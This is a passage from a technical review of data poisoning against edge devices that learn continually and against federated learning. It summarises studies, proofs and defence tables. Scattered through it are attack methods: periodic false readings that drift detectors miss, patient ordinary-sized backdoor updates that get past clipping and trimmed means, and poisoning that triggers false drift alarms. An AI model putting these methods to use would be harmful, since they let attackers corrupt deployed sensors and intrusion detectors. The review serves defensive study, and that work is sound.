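| 64 | 35.0% | 24.8% |
| 200 | 31.0% | 22.3% |

Part of this difference may not come from the attack, because statistics from a small batch are also less reliable on clean data. Targeted attacks on the ordinary method succeeded 84% to 88% of the time at every batch size. A larger batch also takes longer to fill and needs more memory.

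### Slower updates and resets

Su and colleagues tested several defences by adding them to TENT one at a time. They used two kinds of poison, one that makes the model uncertain and one that makes it confidently wrong. The attacker supplied half of the photos.

| Defence | Error, confident poison | Error, uncertain poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Discard uncertain inputs | 46.2% | 35.9% |
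| Also require similar predictions for altered copies | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Also average the weights slowly | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Also reset random weights | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Reset random weights only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

With the first three defences combined, the error was close to the 19.7% that TENT had without an attack. However, processing altered copies takes more computation, and slow averaging needs a second set of weights. Nguyen and Nguyen found that the averaging cut the trigger attack's success rate to about 13%, but blurring, cropping or flipping the false photos brought it back to 41%.

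The resets gave each weight a 1% chance of returning to its original value. They helped on their own but added no benefit when combined with the other defences. Resetting all the weights more often would remove poison sooner, but it would also erase anything useful the model had learned. Cong and colleagues studied a method called TTT, which has a version that returns to its original weights before every input. They tested the version that keeps its changes because it is much more accurate.

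Even resetting the model after every batch would not stop an attack that works within a single batch. The model that recomputes its statistics for each batch keeps nothing from one batch to the next, yet the Distribution Invading Attack succeeded against it more often than against TENT.

Another option is to train the original network on deliberately misleading inputs. Cong and colleagues found that this prevented their attack from reducing TTT's accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on clean photos and made each pass over the training data take about 13 times as long. The manufacturer would do this training before deployment, so it would not add to the device's workload. Simple processing of the input images, such as JPEG compression, did not stop the attack.

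### One user and a small batch

Most of these studies assume a shared server, where anyone can upload photos that are processed alongside other people's. An attacker has fewer ways to supply inputs to a camera with one user. They have to put something in front of the lens, or gain control of the camera or its connection.

A false input shifts the mean more in a small batch. One that is 15 above the others raises the mean by 1.5 in a batch of ten but by only 0.075 in a batch of 200. Park and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel, using batches of three street scenes, one of them false. The attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel in an untouched scene in 69% of attempts, and in none when the network used medians instead of means.

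Small batches also make the attacker's share less predictable. If 20% of inputs are false and arrive at random, a batch of 200 will almost never be at least half false, but about 3% of batches of ten will be. A median no longer guarantees protection in those batches. An attacker who can choose the timing could fill half a small batch, for example by holding an object in front of the camera for five consecutive frames.

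If the attacker controls the only camera, the whole batch is false and a median offers no protection. Stored statistics still limit the damage. If they have a 60% weight, the combined mean moves only 40% as far as the attacker shifts the batch mean.

A device can avoid this influence between inputs by processing each one separately and keeping nothing afterwards. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their tests for that reason, and note that these methods usually perform worse than those that use batches. Processing one input at a time is not enough on its own. The attack on DUA worked because DUA carries its statistics over from each input to the next.

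## Can a device tell poisoning from a real change?

A device can't tell poisoning from a real change using its data alone if the attacker can imitate a real change. It can't adapt if it rejects every change, but if it accepts every change that lasts, it will eventually learn from an attacker who is patient enough. It can distinguish them more reliably when poisoning is rare or has no consistent direction, or when someone can check the change by other means.

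### Two identical streams

Suppose the pressure model's weight is 1.1, and over several months the reference value for a raw reading of 2 rises from 2.2 to 2.4. In one plant, the sensor has aged, and the correct weight is now 1.2. In another, the sensor has not changed and the correct weight is still 1.1, but an attacker has gradually raised the reference values by up to 0.2, copying the pace and noise of real ageing.

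Both devices receive the same numbers in the same order. Any test is a calculation on those numbers, so it gives the same result in both plants. A test that catches 90% of such attacks also rejects 90% of such genuine changes. Collecting more data does not help. An archive of old clean readings does not help either, because the two plants have the same past.

A compromise weight doesn't solve the problem either. A weight of 1.15 is wrong by 0.05 in both plants, and any other weight is wrong by more in one of them.

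The device could limit how fast the model's weight changes, for example to 0.001 a day. The attacker would then need 100 days to move it from 1.1 to 1.2. This gives the owner time to notice, but if the sensor ages faster than the limit allows, the model can't adapt quickly enough.

### Which attacks a learner can withstand

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan study a learner that trains on a series of T tasks. On an edge device, a task could be one full cache. After each task, the learner chooses the weights w that minimise

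average loss on the current task + ½ (w − old w)ᵀ·H·(w − old w)

The second term penalises moving away from the old weights. The matrix H sets how strong the penalty is in each direction, and the defender can choose a new H for every task.

Hu and Duan classify attacks by their frequency, their size, and whether they shift the data on average. A frequent attack poisons a constant share of the tasks however long the series is, while an infrequent one poisons only a fixed number. The size of an attack is the expected sum of the squared changes to one task's data, and an attack is bounded if its size grows more slowly than T. A shifted attack moves the data in some direction on average, while a non-shifted one adds noise that averages zero.

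| Frequency | Size | Shifts the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No defence of this type can guarantee correct weights |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No defence of this type can guarantee correct weights |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Weights converge to the correct ones if the learner checks its updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Weights converge, and a suitable H speeds this up |

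The proof for the first row needs only one weight. Let every raw reading be 1, let the attacker add Δ to every label, and let c be the share of its old error that the learner keeps after a task. Then

expected error after T tasks = Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (initial error − Δ)

If the product shrinks to zero, the initial error disappears, but the learner ends up wrong by Δ. For example, if the weight starts at 1.0, the correct value is 1.1, Δ is 0.1 and c is always 0.9, the expected weight after 50 tasks is 1.199. If the product does not shrink to zero, part of the initial error remains even without an attack.

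The attacker in this proof poisons every task, so the result doesn't rule out a defence against an attacker who poisons 5% of them. The proof also treats the values of c as fixed in advance, but choosing them from the data would not help the learner, because the two streams are identical.

When a large attack only adds noise, averaging over T tasks divides the variance of that noise by at most T, so averaging doesn't help if the attacker's variance grows in proportion to T.

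### A check that ignores older damage

When poisoning is infrequent, the learner can try to find and discard the poisoned tasks. A large update is suspicious because a poisoned task may be damaging a good model, but it may also come from a clean task repairing the damage from an earlier attack.

Hu and Duan solve this by combining two successive updates so that the model's older state cancels out. With one weight, suppose each task moves the weight a fraction b of the way towards the value that fits that task best. Their score is then

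|latest update − (1 − b) × previous update| / b

The score equals the size of the difference between the best-fitting values of the two latest tasks. Suppose an old attack has left the pressure model's weight at 0.80, and b is 0.4. Two clean tasks, both with a best-fitting value of 1.1, move the weight to 0.92 and then to 0.992, in updates of 0.12 and 0.072. The score is (0.072 − 0.6 × 0.12)/0.4 = 0, so the repair causes no alarm. If the second task is instead poisoned and has a best-fitting value of 0.5, the second update is −0.168 and the score is 0.6.

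When a model has many weights, matrices serve the same purpose in the directions that both tasks' data cover. If the score exceeds a threshold, either task could be the poisoned one, so the learner returns to the weights it had before learning either task.

Hu and Duan prove that the expected squared error of the final weights is then at most proportional to K²/(εT), where K is the number of poisoned tasks and ε is the permitted probability of any false alarm in the whole series. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks therefore quadruples the bound.

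However, the theorem assumes that the correct weights are the same in every task. It allows the inputs to change but excludes real drift, in which the relation between inputs and answers changes. If the best-fitting value suddenly moved from 1.1 to 1.2, the score would be the same whether the cause was a real change or an attack. An attacker who moved that value by 0.001 per task would produce a score of only 0.001, though this attack takes many tasks and so counts as frequent.

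The theorem also covers only linear models and poisoned labels. Its penalty H grows with every task, so the learner becomes slower to change, much like a detector that keeps all its data.

Hu and Duan counter frequent, bounded noise by adjusting H instead of discarding tasks. An attacker does the most damage by concentrating the noise where the data constrain the weights least. In the power-plant forecaster, for example, if air pressure hardly varied, a little noise in the energy figures could change air pressure's weight a lot. The defence penalises changes in such directions more strongly, so that no single direction is especially vulnerable. In the special case they analyse, the defence lowers the error bound, which falls in proportion to 1/T with or without it.

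### How well the check worked

Hu and Duan tested the check on two collections of 50,000 small photos. They split each collection into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them. For one collection, a large pre-trained network turned each photo into 768 numbers, and only a final layer kept learning. The attacker added 10 to each number. The alarm threshold was 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores.

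The check found all the attacks on both collections. With the pre-trained network, accuracy stayed close to that of a learner that was never attacked. But Hu and Duan had shuffled the photos before splitting them, so there was no real drift between tasks. The results therefore don't show how often the check would reject a genuine change. The attacker also didn't try to keep the score low.

They compared this with a learner that stored five or ten clean photos per class. That learner coped with the ten poisoned tasks better than one that had neither stored photos nor the check. When the attacker added carefully chosen noise to every task, the learner with stored photos did worse than the learners that penalised weight changes.

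The full check must store 3p² + 2p numbers for a model with p weights. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix reduces this to about 5p. The table assumes four bytes per number.

| Model | Weights | Full matrices | Diagonals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant forecaster | 4 | 224 bytes | 80 bytes |
| Brain-signal network on the GAP9 board | 7,900 | 749 MB | 158 kB |
| Image network that Hu and Duan trained from scratch | 620,000 | 4.6 TB | 12.4 MB |

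The full version suits only models with very few weights. The diagonal version replaces matrix inversions with divisions and would fit on many small devices, although 158 kB is more than half the memory of the basic microcontroller board. Hu and Duan used diagonals for the image network in the last row, and the check still found every attack.

### Triggering a drift detector

Many devices use a drift detector to make this decision, monitoring the model's errors or the statistics of recent data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warns that most of these methods ignore attackers, who can study a detector's behaviour and then evade it.

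An attacker can deliberately set off a false alarm, making a device detect a change that hasn't happened. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, distinguish this from an attack during a real change. False alarms during a stable period make the device learn the poison, while false samples during a real change slow its adaptation or prevent it.

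One study tested five existing detectors on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million samples. In one attack, 5% to 25% of the samples received false labels. In another, the researchers inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial samples, each forming a consistent false pattern. The blocks did more damage than the false labels with every detector on every stream, although even 100 blocks made up just 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.26% of the longest.

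The size of the damage is less certain. The paper defines its robustness score as the share of accuracy lost but treats higher scores as better, so the scores probably show the share retained. On the longest stream, the existing detectors scored only 0.17 to 0.26 under the block attack. To produce scores that low, a block of 250 samples would have had to spoil most predictions for at least the next 96,000 samples, and the paper doesn't explain why recovery would take so long.

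Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector scored 0.60 to 0.90 under the same attack. It is a small network that learns to reproduce recent samples and their labels, and it reduces the influence of samples that look corrupted. They assume that real drift becomes increasingly common in the stream, while attacks are intermittent and make up a small share of the stream. An attacker who controls a device's only sensor can break both assumptions.

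The number of alarms is also a poor guide to the amount of poison. *Online AutoML* counted the alarms of a detector called EDDM, which measures how far apart a classifier's errors are. The classifiers were a single decision tree and a group of trees (leveraging bagging).

| Classifier and attack | Alarms, no poison | 40% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, false labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
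| Single tree, noisy inputs | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Group of trees, false labels | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Group of trees, noisy inputs | 0 | 24 | 0 |

An operator who took each alarm as a sign of poisoning would have been wrong 13 times about the single tree on clean data.

### Hiding from a drift detector

Many detectors compare two windows of data, such as the latest 100 readings and the 100 before them. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes such detectors miss. Detectors that use two sliding windows of equal length miss the changes that repeat with a period of one window.

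Suppose a detector compares two sliding windows of 100 readings each, and an attacker alternates between 50 genuine and 50 false readings. Each window then always contains 50 of each kind, so the two look alike. In 500 simulated runs with this kind of pattern, such a detector found no significant change. A detector that compared the latest 100 readings with the first 150 found a significant change in at least 90% of runs.

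Combining detectors makes poisoning harder to hide, because a change has to escape all of them. An attacker who switches between false and genuine readings every 50 readings can escape a detector that compares windows of 100, because every window contains 50 false readings. If the device also compares windows of 70, one window can contain 50 false readings and the next only 20, which exposes the change. The attacker could still escape both detectors by switching every five readings. Both window sizes are multiples of ten, so half the readings in every window would be false.

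Some detectors examine each input separately, so they miss changes in how inputs vary together. If pressure and flow each stay within their usual ranges but stop rising at the same time, such a detector does not flag the change.

For an attacker, fooling a model can conflict with fooling its drift detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a classifier that separates malware from harmless programs. The attacker plants a backdoor by putting a trigger in harmless programs and adding them to the training data. Analysts inspect the 500 of the 6,212 new programs that the drift detector ranks as most unusual.

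In one test, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 raised the attack's success rate against the classifier alone from 87% to 91%. But it also moved the triggered malware further from the centre of the harmless programs inside the drift detector, from a distance of 1.15 to 2.33, which made an inspection more likely. The detector had to learn to reproduce all the poisoned programs and had too little room for them near that centre. With a larger detector, the distance fell slightly, so defenders can't rely on heavier poisoning to expose the malware.

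### Why starting again helps the attacker

A drift alarm often leads a device to replace its model. In the usual procedure, as Korycki and Krawczyk describe it, the device starts storing recent samples when it gets an early warning and trains a new model on them in the background. If the warning becomes an alarm, the device switches to the new model.

This discards the protection of a long history. If an anomaly detector has computed its mean from 10,000 genuine readings, the logarithmic bound for detectors that keep every reading implies that an attacker needs about 17,000 false ones to move that mean by one radius. But if the attacker can set off the drift alarm and then fill the store with 250 false readings, the new model learns only from those, much like the second network in the cooling-fan attack.

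The device could keep the old model until someone confirms that the change is real. That takes memory for two models, and the device still needs a rule for which one to use in the meantime.

### Evidence from outside the stream

Probability theory shows what kind of evidence would help. Start with the odds that a change is real and not poisoning, as they stood before the data arrived. Then

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the change is real / probability if it is poisoning)

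For the two identical streams, the fraction is 1. If an operator thought beforehand that ageing was 20 times as likely as an attack, the odds are still 20 to 1 after the data arrive. Only evidence that would differ between the two plants, and that the attacker cannot fake, can change those odds.

A trusted reference sample can provide such evidence. Suppose a technician applies a known pressure of 2.2 bar, for which an unchanged sensor would give a raw reading of 2.0 and an aged one 1.83. If the sensor reads 2.0 and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, that reading is about 259 times as likely from an unchanged sensor as from an aged one. The odds change from 20 to 1 in favour of ageing to about 13 to 1 against it. The reference instrument might be broken rather than under attack, but the device should ignore its values in either case.

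A second sensor can confirm a change in the world, such as a pump that now runs at higher pressure. It is less useful when one sensor ages, because ageing and tampering both make the sensors disagree. It does not help if the attacker controls both sensors.

Maintenance records can explain a sudden change. If a technician replaced a bearing on Tuesday and the vibration changed that afternoon, real drift becomes much more likely. But an attacker who knows the schedule could start poisoning the data that same day, and one who can edit the records could log a repair that never happened.

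Knowledge of normal patterns can also help. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network where demand follows a daily and weekly rhythm. A drift detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows reacted mainly to the leak. They deliberately used the blind spot of sliding windows to hide a change they expected. An attacker could exploit the same blind spot by repeating a false pattern every week.

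People can weigh all this evidence, but their time is limited. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that false samples which seem new and informative can use up the budget for expert labelling, even if the experts recognise every one. Yang and colleagues assume that people label every training sample correctly, but the attack still works because the poisoned programs really are harmless. Analysts would have to notice the trigger as well as judge whether each program is harmful.

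Without outside evidence, the device can only limit the damage. Bose and colleagues calculate such limits without deciding which samples are false, but they assume that genuine data come from one fixed distribution. If that distribution can change, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. When a real change is 20 times as likely as poisoning, accepting it makes sense unless learning from poison would do more than 20 times as much harm as ignoring real drift. The harm might not be that much greater for a device that only records pressures, but it easily could be for one that controls a safety valve, which should keep its old model until a technician has checked the sensor.

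## Does sharing updates between devices spread poison or dilute it?

When a server averages updates from many devices, it dilutes a single poisoned update but spreads the remaining effect to every device, including ones the attacker never touched. The strength of that effect depends mainly on the share of devices under attack and on whether the server limits the size of each update.

### One round with 100 devices

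In federated averaging, the most common form of federated learning, the server starts a round by sending the shared model to some or all of the devices. Each device trains the model on its own cache and sends back an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

Suppose 100 devices share the pressure model, its weight is already correct at 1.1, and every cache holds the sample (2, 2.2). An attacker changes the reference value on one device to 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, that device's update is −0.24, while the other 99 devices have no error and their updates are zero. Averaging the 100 updates lowers the shared weight by 0.0024, to 1.0976. If the false value stays in place, the other devices' updates push the weight back toward 1.1 in each later round, and it settles at 1.094.

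Someone who controls the device's software can change the shared weight much more. They can skip the training and send an update of −50, which lowers the weight by 0.5 in one round.

The server can prevent this by shrinking every update larger than 0.3 to 0.3. The compromised device can then move the shared weight by at most 0.003 per round, and the honest devices cancel that out once the error reaches about 0.008.

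The usual averaging method also gives more weight to devices with more samples. If one device reports 10,000 samples and the other 99 have 100 each, the first device gets about half the total weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) weights all devices equally to rule this out.

### False data or false updates

An attacker who can only feed data to an honest device has less freedom than one who controls its updates, because the device still computes the update and some updates cannot result from any data. But this attacker doesn't have to break into devices, so they can reach more of them. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of up to 0.1% of devices in a large system, or to control the updates of up to 0.01%.

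Earlier research on indiscriminate attacks usually assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to either buy and modify phones at about $25 each or rent or build a large botnet, and then keep up with every change to the app.

### Infected devices behind honest gateways

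Household devices may be easier to compromise. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) studied home gateways that learn the normal traffic of each type of connected device and share their updates. The attacker infects a device such as a weather station, but not the gateway. The infected device mixes a little malware traffic into its normal traffic, and the gateway trains on whatever raises no alarm. The shared model gradually learns to accept the malware traffic, so gateways in other homes stop detecting it too.

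The team used recorded traffic from 46 devices and from the Mirai malware. On average, malware traffic could reach 36.7% of normal traffic volume before a gateway detected it. In a simulation with 100 gateways, 20 of them with an infected device, malware traffic at 35% of normal volume was enough to make the shared model accept all of it. The attack succeeded completely unless 5% or fewer of the gateways had an infected device.

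Two server defences failed when 25 of the 100 gateways received poison. One sorted the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. It caught the attack when malware traffic was at 30% of normal volume but missed it at 20%. The other limited the size of updates and added random noise to the shared model. The attack still succeeded completely after four rounds because the poisoned updates were normal in size. The strongest noise also made the model reject about 6% of normal traffic.

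The simulated homes probably resembled each other more than real ones do, because the researchers divided the same recordings among them. A quarter of all homes is also a lot for an attacker to control, but a flaw in one popular product could expose many homes at once, which makes a large share more plausible here than for phones.

### Does a realistic share do little damage?

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks on much larger simulated systems, in which the server randomly picked 25 to 50 devices each round. The table shows accuracy with plain averaging.

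| Task | Devices | No attack | False data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photos | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting results are uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports losses of about 5 points for false data and 2 for false updates. The lowest share also can't be a literal count of devices in every test, since 0.01% of 1,000 devices is a tenth of a device.

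The server's random selection of devices provides much of the protection. If 0.1% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50, the chance that a round includes a compromised device is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. If 0.01% are compromised, the chance is 0.5%. When the server also used a simple defence, such as a limit on update size, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point at both of these rates. The same was usually true when 1% of devices were compromised.

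The results for plain averaging are less reassuring for devices that never stop learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the model's highest accuracy under attack, which may have come before the server first picked a compromised device. They acknowledge that a single false update from such a device can prevent all further learning. If the chance of picking one is 0.5% per round, the server would first do so after 200 rounds on average. For a system that runs for years, their evidence therefore supports averaging with a size limit on updates, but not plain averaging.

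It also doesn't contradict the home-gateway study, which tested a targeted attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simply flipping labels can plant a backdoor even in a system with strong defences. The size of the system also matters, because in a factory with 100 gateways, one compromised gateway is 1% of the total, ten times the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false data.

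### What newer tests add

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of 100 devices compromised. The server picked ten devices per round and took a plain average of their updates. When the devices differed in their data, speed and connections, several attacks that worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unreliable, and compromising more devices didn't always help. One attack on shopping records succeeded only when so many devices were compromised that ordinary accuracy collapsed, so an operator would notice it. But several attacks still worked well on photos and text.

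Some attacks depend on coordination between compromised devices, which random selection disrupts. Dao and colleagues tested one that gives each compromised device a different piece of the trigger. With 10% of devices compromised, it succeeded 38% of the time on small photos, compared with 58% for an ordinary trigger.

Compromising a smaller share of devices does not necessarily weaken a backdoor proportionally. In tests with 5,600 devices, *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) found only modest differences between compromising 0.1% and 1% of them.

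Many researchers still assume that a much larger share of devices is malicious. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), which protects networks of connected devices, uses 10% to 50%. *XFED* (2026) simulates 10,000 devices but makes 20% of them malicious, so a typical round of 100 devices includes about 20 attackers.

Other ways of combining models can dilute poison more. In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) flipped 60% of the training labels on one of three devices that detect network attacks. That device's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the shared model's accuracy stayed stable. But their server pools decision trees from all the devices instead of averaging weights, so the result may not apply to neural networks.

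### Sharing what devices learn without labels

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of learning with and without sharing. It simulated ten devices that used TENT to adapt to unlabelled, heavily damaged photos and averaged the results. Five devices were malicious and altered half the photos in each of their batches. They had access to the shared model but not to the other devices' data or updates, so they estimated the next shared model from earlier ones and designed the altered photos to attack that estimate.

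For the malicious devices, the table gives accuracy on the half of their photos that they left unaltered.

| Condition | Honest devices, 10 classes | Malicious devices, 10 classes | Honest devices, 100 classes | Malicious devices, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no sharing | 81.0% | 74.3% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| Attack, with sharing | 78.0% | 75.4% | 55.2% | 56.1% |

Without an attack, accuracy with sharing was 81.2% for ten classes and 68.1% for 100. In the 100-class test, sharing diluted the poison on the malicious devices, raising their accuracy by three points, but lowered the honest devices' accuracy by 12. Sharing reduced average accuracy across all ten devices from 60.1% to 55.6%, so it increased the total damage as well as spreading it. The honest devices were only two points more accurate than if they had never adapted.

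Half is an extreme share of devices to poison, and none of the team's four methods of combining updates was designed to resist poisoning. Some of the measured damage is also unexplained. With CoTTA instead of TENT, the honest devices lost 4.5 points in the 100-class test even without sharing, when no poison could reach them.

### Clipping and trimming on the server

The size limit in the pressure example is called clipping. For a model with many weights, the server computes the length of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared values). If the length exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies the whole update by τ/length.

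Other rules replace the average. A trimmed mean discards the m largest and m smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. A rule called Krum compares whole updates and uses only the one closest to its neighbours.

None of this adds work for the devices, which train and send updates as before. Storing 100 updates for the brain-signal network with 7,900 weights takes about 3.2 MB. That is trivial for a server but 12 times the memory of the basic microcontroller board. Clipping takes about as much computation as averaging, while Krum takes more because it compares every pair of updates.

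Dao and colleagues tested these rules against a backdoor in a photo classifier, with 10% of devices compromised. In one attack, the compromised devices sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. In the other, they sent ordinary-sized updates whenever the server picked them during 300 rounds. The table shows the backdoor's success rate.

| Server's rule | Enlarged updates, one round | Ordinary-sized updates, 300 rounds |
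|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Clipping and trimming stopped the enlarged updates but not the patient attack. Krum failed to stop the enlarged updates because they were similar to one another and it treated them as the consensus.

These rules can also suppress updates from honest devices. Suppose five of the 100 pressure sensors have aged and now need a weight of 1.2. With a raw reading of 2, each sends an update of +0.04 while the other 95 send zero. A trimmed mean that discards five values at each end removes all five updates in every round, so the shared model never adjusts for ageing. Clipping updates at 0.03 would slow the adjustment but not prevent it.

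Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on small photos, with no attack and with data that differed between devices. Clipping and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging at 86.6% accuracy, while taking the median for each weight reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Detectors that expel suspicious devices can be worse. Dao and colleagues found that 60% of the updates rejected by one such detector, FLDetector, came from honest devices.

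Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed listed any protection against poisoning. Some platforms encrypt updates so that the server can read only their sum, which protects privacy but prevents the server from trimming individual values.

### When the rounds never end

Rounds without an attacker can remove poison. If the attacker in the pressure example leaves, the honest devices remove 40% of the remaining error in each round. Backdoors fade more slowly. In the patient attack on plain averaging, the backdoor still worked more than half the time for 263 rounds after the attackers stopped.

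Dao and colleagues found that when the server adds a larger fraction of each average update to the shared model, the model forgets a backdoor faster but also learns it faster during the attack. They recommend a fraction of 0.4 to 0.6.

Some attacks remain effective through many rounds of clean updates. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), backdoors from continuous poisoning took 53 clean rounds to fall below a 25% success rate, while those from occasional, gradual poisoning took 250. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an optimised backdoor that stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds after the attackers left.

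These figures may not carry over to devices whose data drift. Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift* that federated learning studies commonly use fixed datasets. New data could overwrite a backdoor faster, but they also give an attacker new samples to falsify.

Attackers can also return before the poison has faded. If 0.1% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50 devices per round, a compromised device takes part about once every 20 rounds. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) argues that the server therefore has to keep a record of how devices behaved in earlier rounds, because checking each round separately misses attacks spread over many. An expelled attacker may also rejoin under a new identity. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive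 Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) uses cryptographic identity checks to prevent this. Those checks would not stop the infected weather station, because the gateway that sends its poison to the server has not been compromised and has a valid identity.

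## Which defences fit on a small device?

A microcontroller can limit the size of each update, save one or two copies of a small model, and test new versions on a handful of trusted readings. Storing a large amount of recent data for later inspection usually requires a gateway or a server. Each of these defences fails against some attackers, and hardly anyone has tested them against poisoning on a device that trains its own model.

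### Filtering samples before training

A filter determines which new samples the device trains on. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied four filters for a linear classifier that chooses between two classes and takes one gradient step per sample:

- A size limit rejects any input whose length, calculated as in clipping, is too large.
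- A trusted labeller, human or automatic, supplies every label, so the attacker can choose only the inputs.
- A distance filter rejects a sample that lies more than τ from the centre of the class named on its label.
- A slab filter measures that distance only along the line that joins the two class centres.

With μ₊ and μ₋ as the centres of the two classes, the slab filter accepts an input x with label y if

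|(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

The device computes the filter's centres once from clean data and never updates them, so false samples can't move the filter as they moved Kloft and Laskov's sphere. The attacker knows the filter and its threshold, and wants to push the classifier's weights to chosen values.

Suppose a motor monitor has one input, and readings centre on +1 for faulty motors (y = +1) and on −1 for healthy ones (y = −1). The monitor reports a fault when w·x is positive, so its single weight w should be positive. One update is

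new w = w + η·y·x / (1 + e^(y·w·x))

The denominator is always positive, so the weight moves up if y·x is positive and down if y·x is negative. The attacker wants a negative weight, which would make every answer wrong.

With a distance threshold of 0.5, the filter accepts a reading labelled "faulty" only between 0.5 and 1.5, and one labelled "healthy" only between −1.5 and −0.5. Every accepted sample then raises the weight. Wang and colleagues call this the hard regime. With a threshold of 1.2, the attacker can send a reading of −0.2 labelled "faulty", which lowers the weight. This is the easy regime, where a simple attack needs few samples and each tenfold gain in precision requires only a fixed number of extra samples. The size limit is always in the easy regime because it accepts small inputs with either label.

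In the intermediate regime, the difficulty of the attack depends heavily on which readings the filter accepts. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the attacker wants it to be 1, and η is 1. An attacker who can choose any reading needs only one, with a value of 1.63. If the filter accepts only readings of exactly 10, the attacker needs at least eight, and if it accepts only readings of exactly 20, at least 551, because the classifier is already so confident about large readings that it learns almost nothing from them. If the filter accepts only readings of 2.5, the first one moves the weight past the target to 1.06, and the attacker can't bring it back down. The theory counts this as a failed attack, though the overshoot would hardly matter to a real attacker.

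### What the number of inputs and the threshold change

How much harm an attacker can do depends on the learning task. In one proved example, the classifier's only defence is a size limit, and the attacker adds one false sample for every ten clean ones. If there is a single input and its sign gives the label, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean samples.

The other example has 10,000 inputs, and only one of them is nonzero in each clean sample. A clean sample therefore corrects one weight, while a false sample can push down 1,000. Such a false sample lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, and ten clean samples together raise it by at most 5.2. The classifier has a more than 99% chance of getting at least half of the first million clean samples wrong.

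In tests on real data, the number of input features did not reliably predict the damage. Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the samples in streams of 400 to 1,000. Tumour records with nine features were the hardest to poison, but film reviews with 100 were easier than images with 784. The images were well centred and similar in size, so the classifier learned them quickly and clean samples soon repaired the damage.

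The slab filter worked best on all four datasets. Poisoning remained hard even when the filter's threshold kept 70% to 80% of the clean samples. A distance filter is less effective when each sample has many inputs. If each of 784 inputs varies randomly by about 0.2, a typical genuine sample lies 0.2 × √784 = 5.6 from its class centre, so a threshold large enough to accept it also lets in many harmful samples. The slab filter measures deviation along a single line, where the same sample deviates by only about 0.2.

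Error rates were usually lowest when the filter's threshold kept 70% or 90% of the clean samples. Stricter thresholds slowed learning, and looser ones let in too much poison. Even a well-chosen filter may therefore discard up to 30% of clean samples.

For a model with 800 inputs, a slab filter needs about 3.2 kB to store the direction between the class centres, plus 800 multiplications per sample. This fits in memory, but the filter also needs a label for every sample, and the study built it from 100 to 5,000 clean labelled samples. The filter also assumes that the classes stay where they are. In the motor example, if ageing moves healthy readings from −1 to 0, a threshold of 0.5 rejects nearly all of them.

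An attacker can also pass the slab filter by using input features that it ignores. If healthy and faulty motors have the same average temperature, a false sample can contain an extreme temperature and still pass. A backdoor could use that extreme temperature as its trigger. Wang and colleagues left backdoors, targeted attacks and neural networks to future work.

### A defence that ruins the clean model

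Another option is to train on deliberately poisoned copies of the data so that the model learns to cope with them. *Online AutoML* tested this on recorded traffic from connected devices. For a group of decision trees called streaming random patches, the results with flipped labels were:

| Share of samples poisoned | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.6% | 11.2% |
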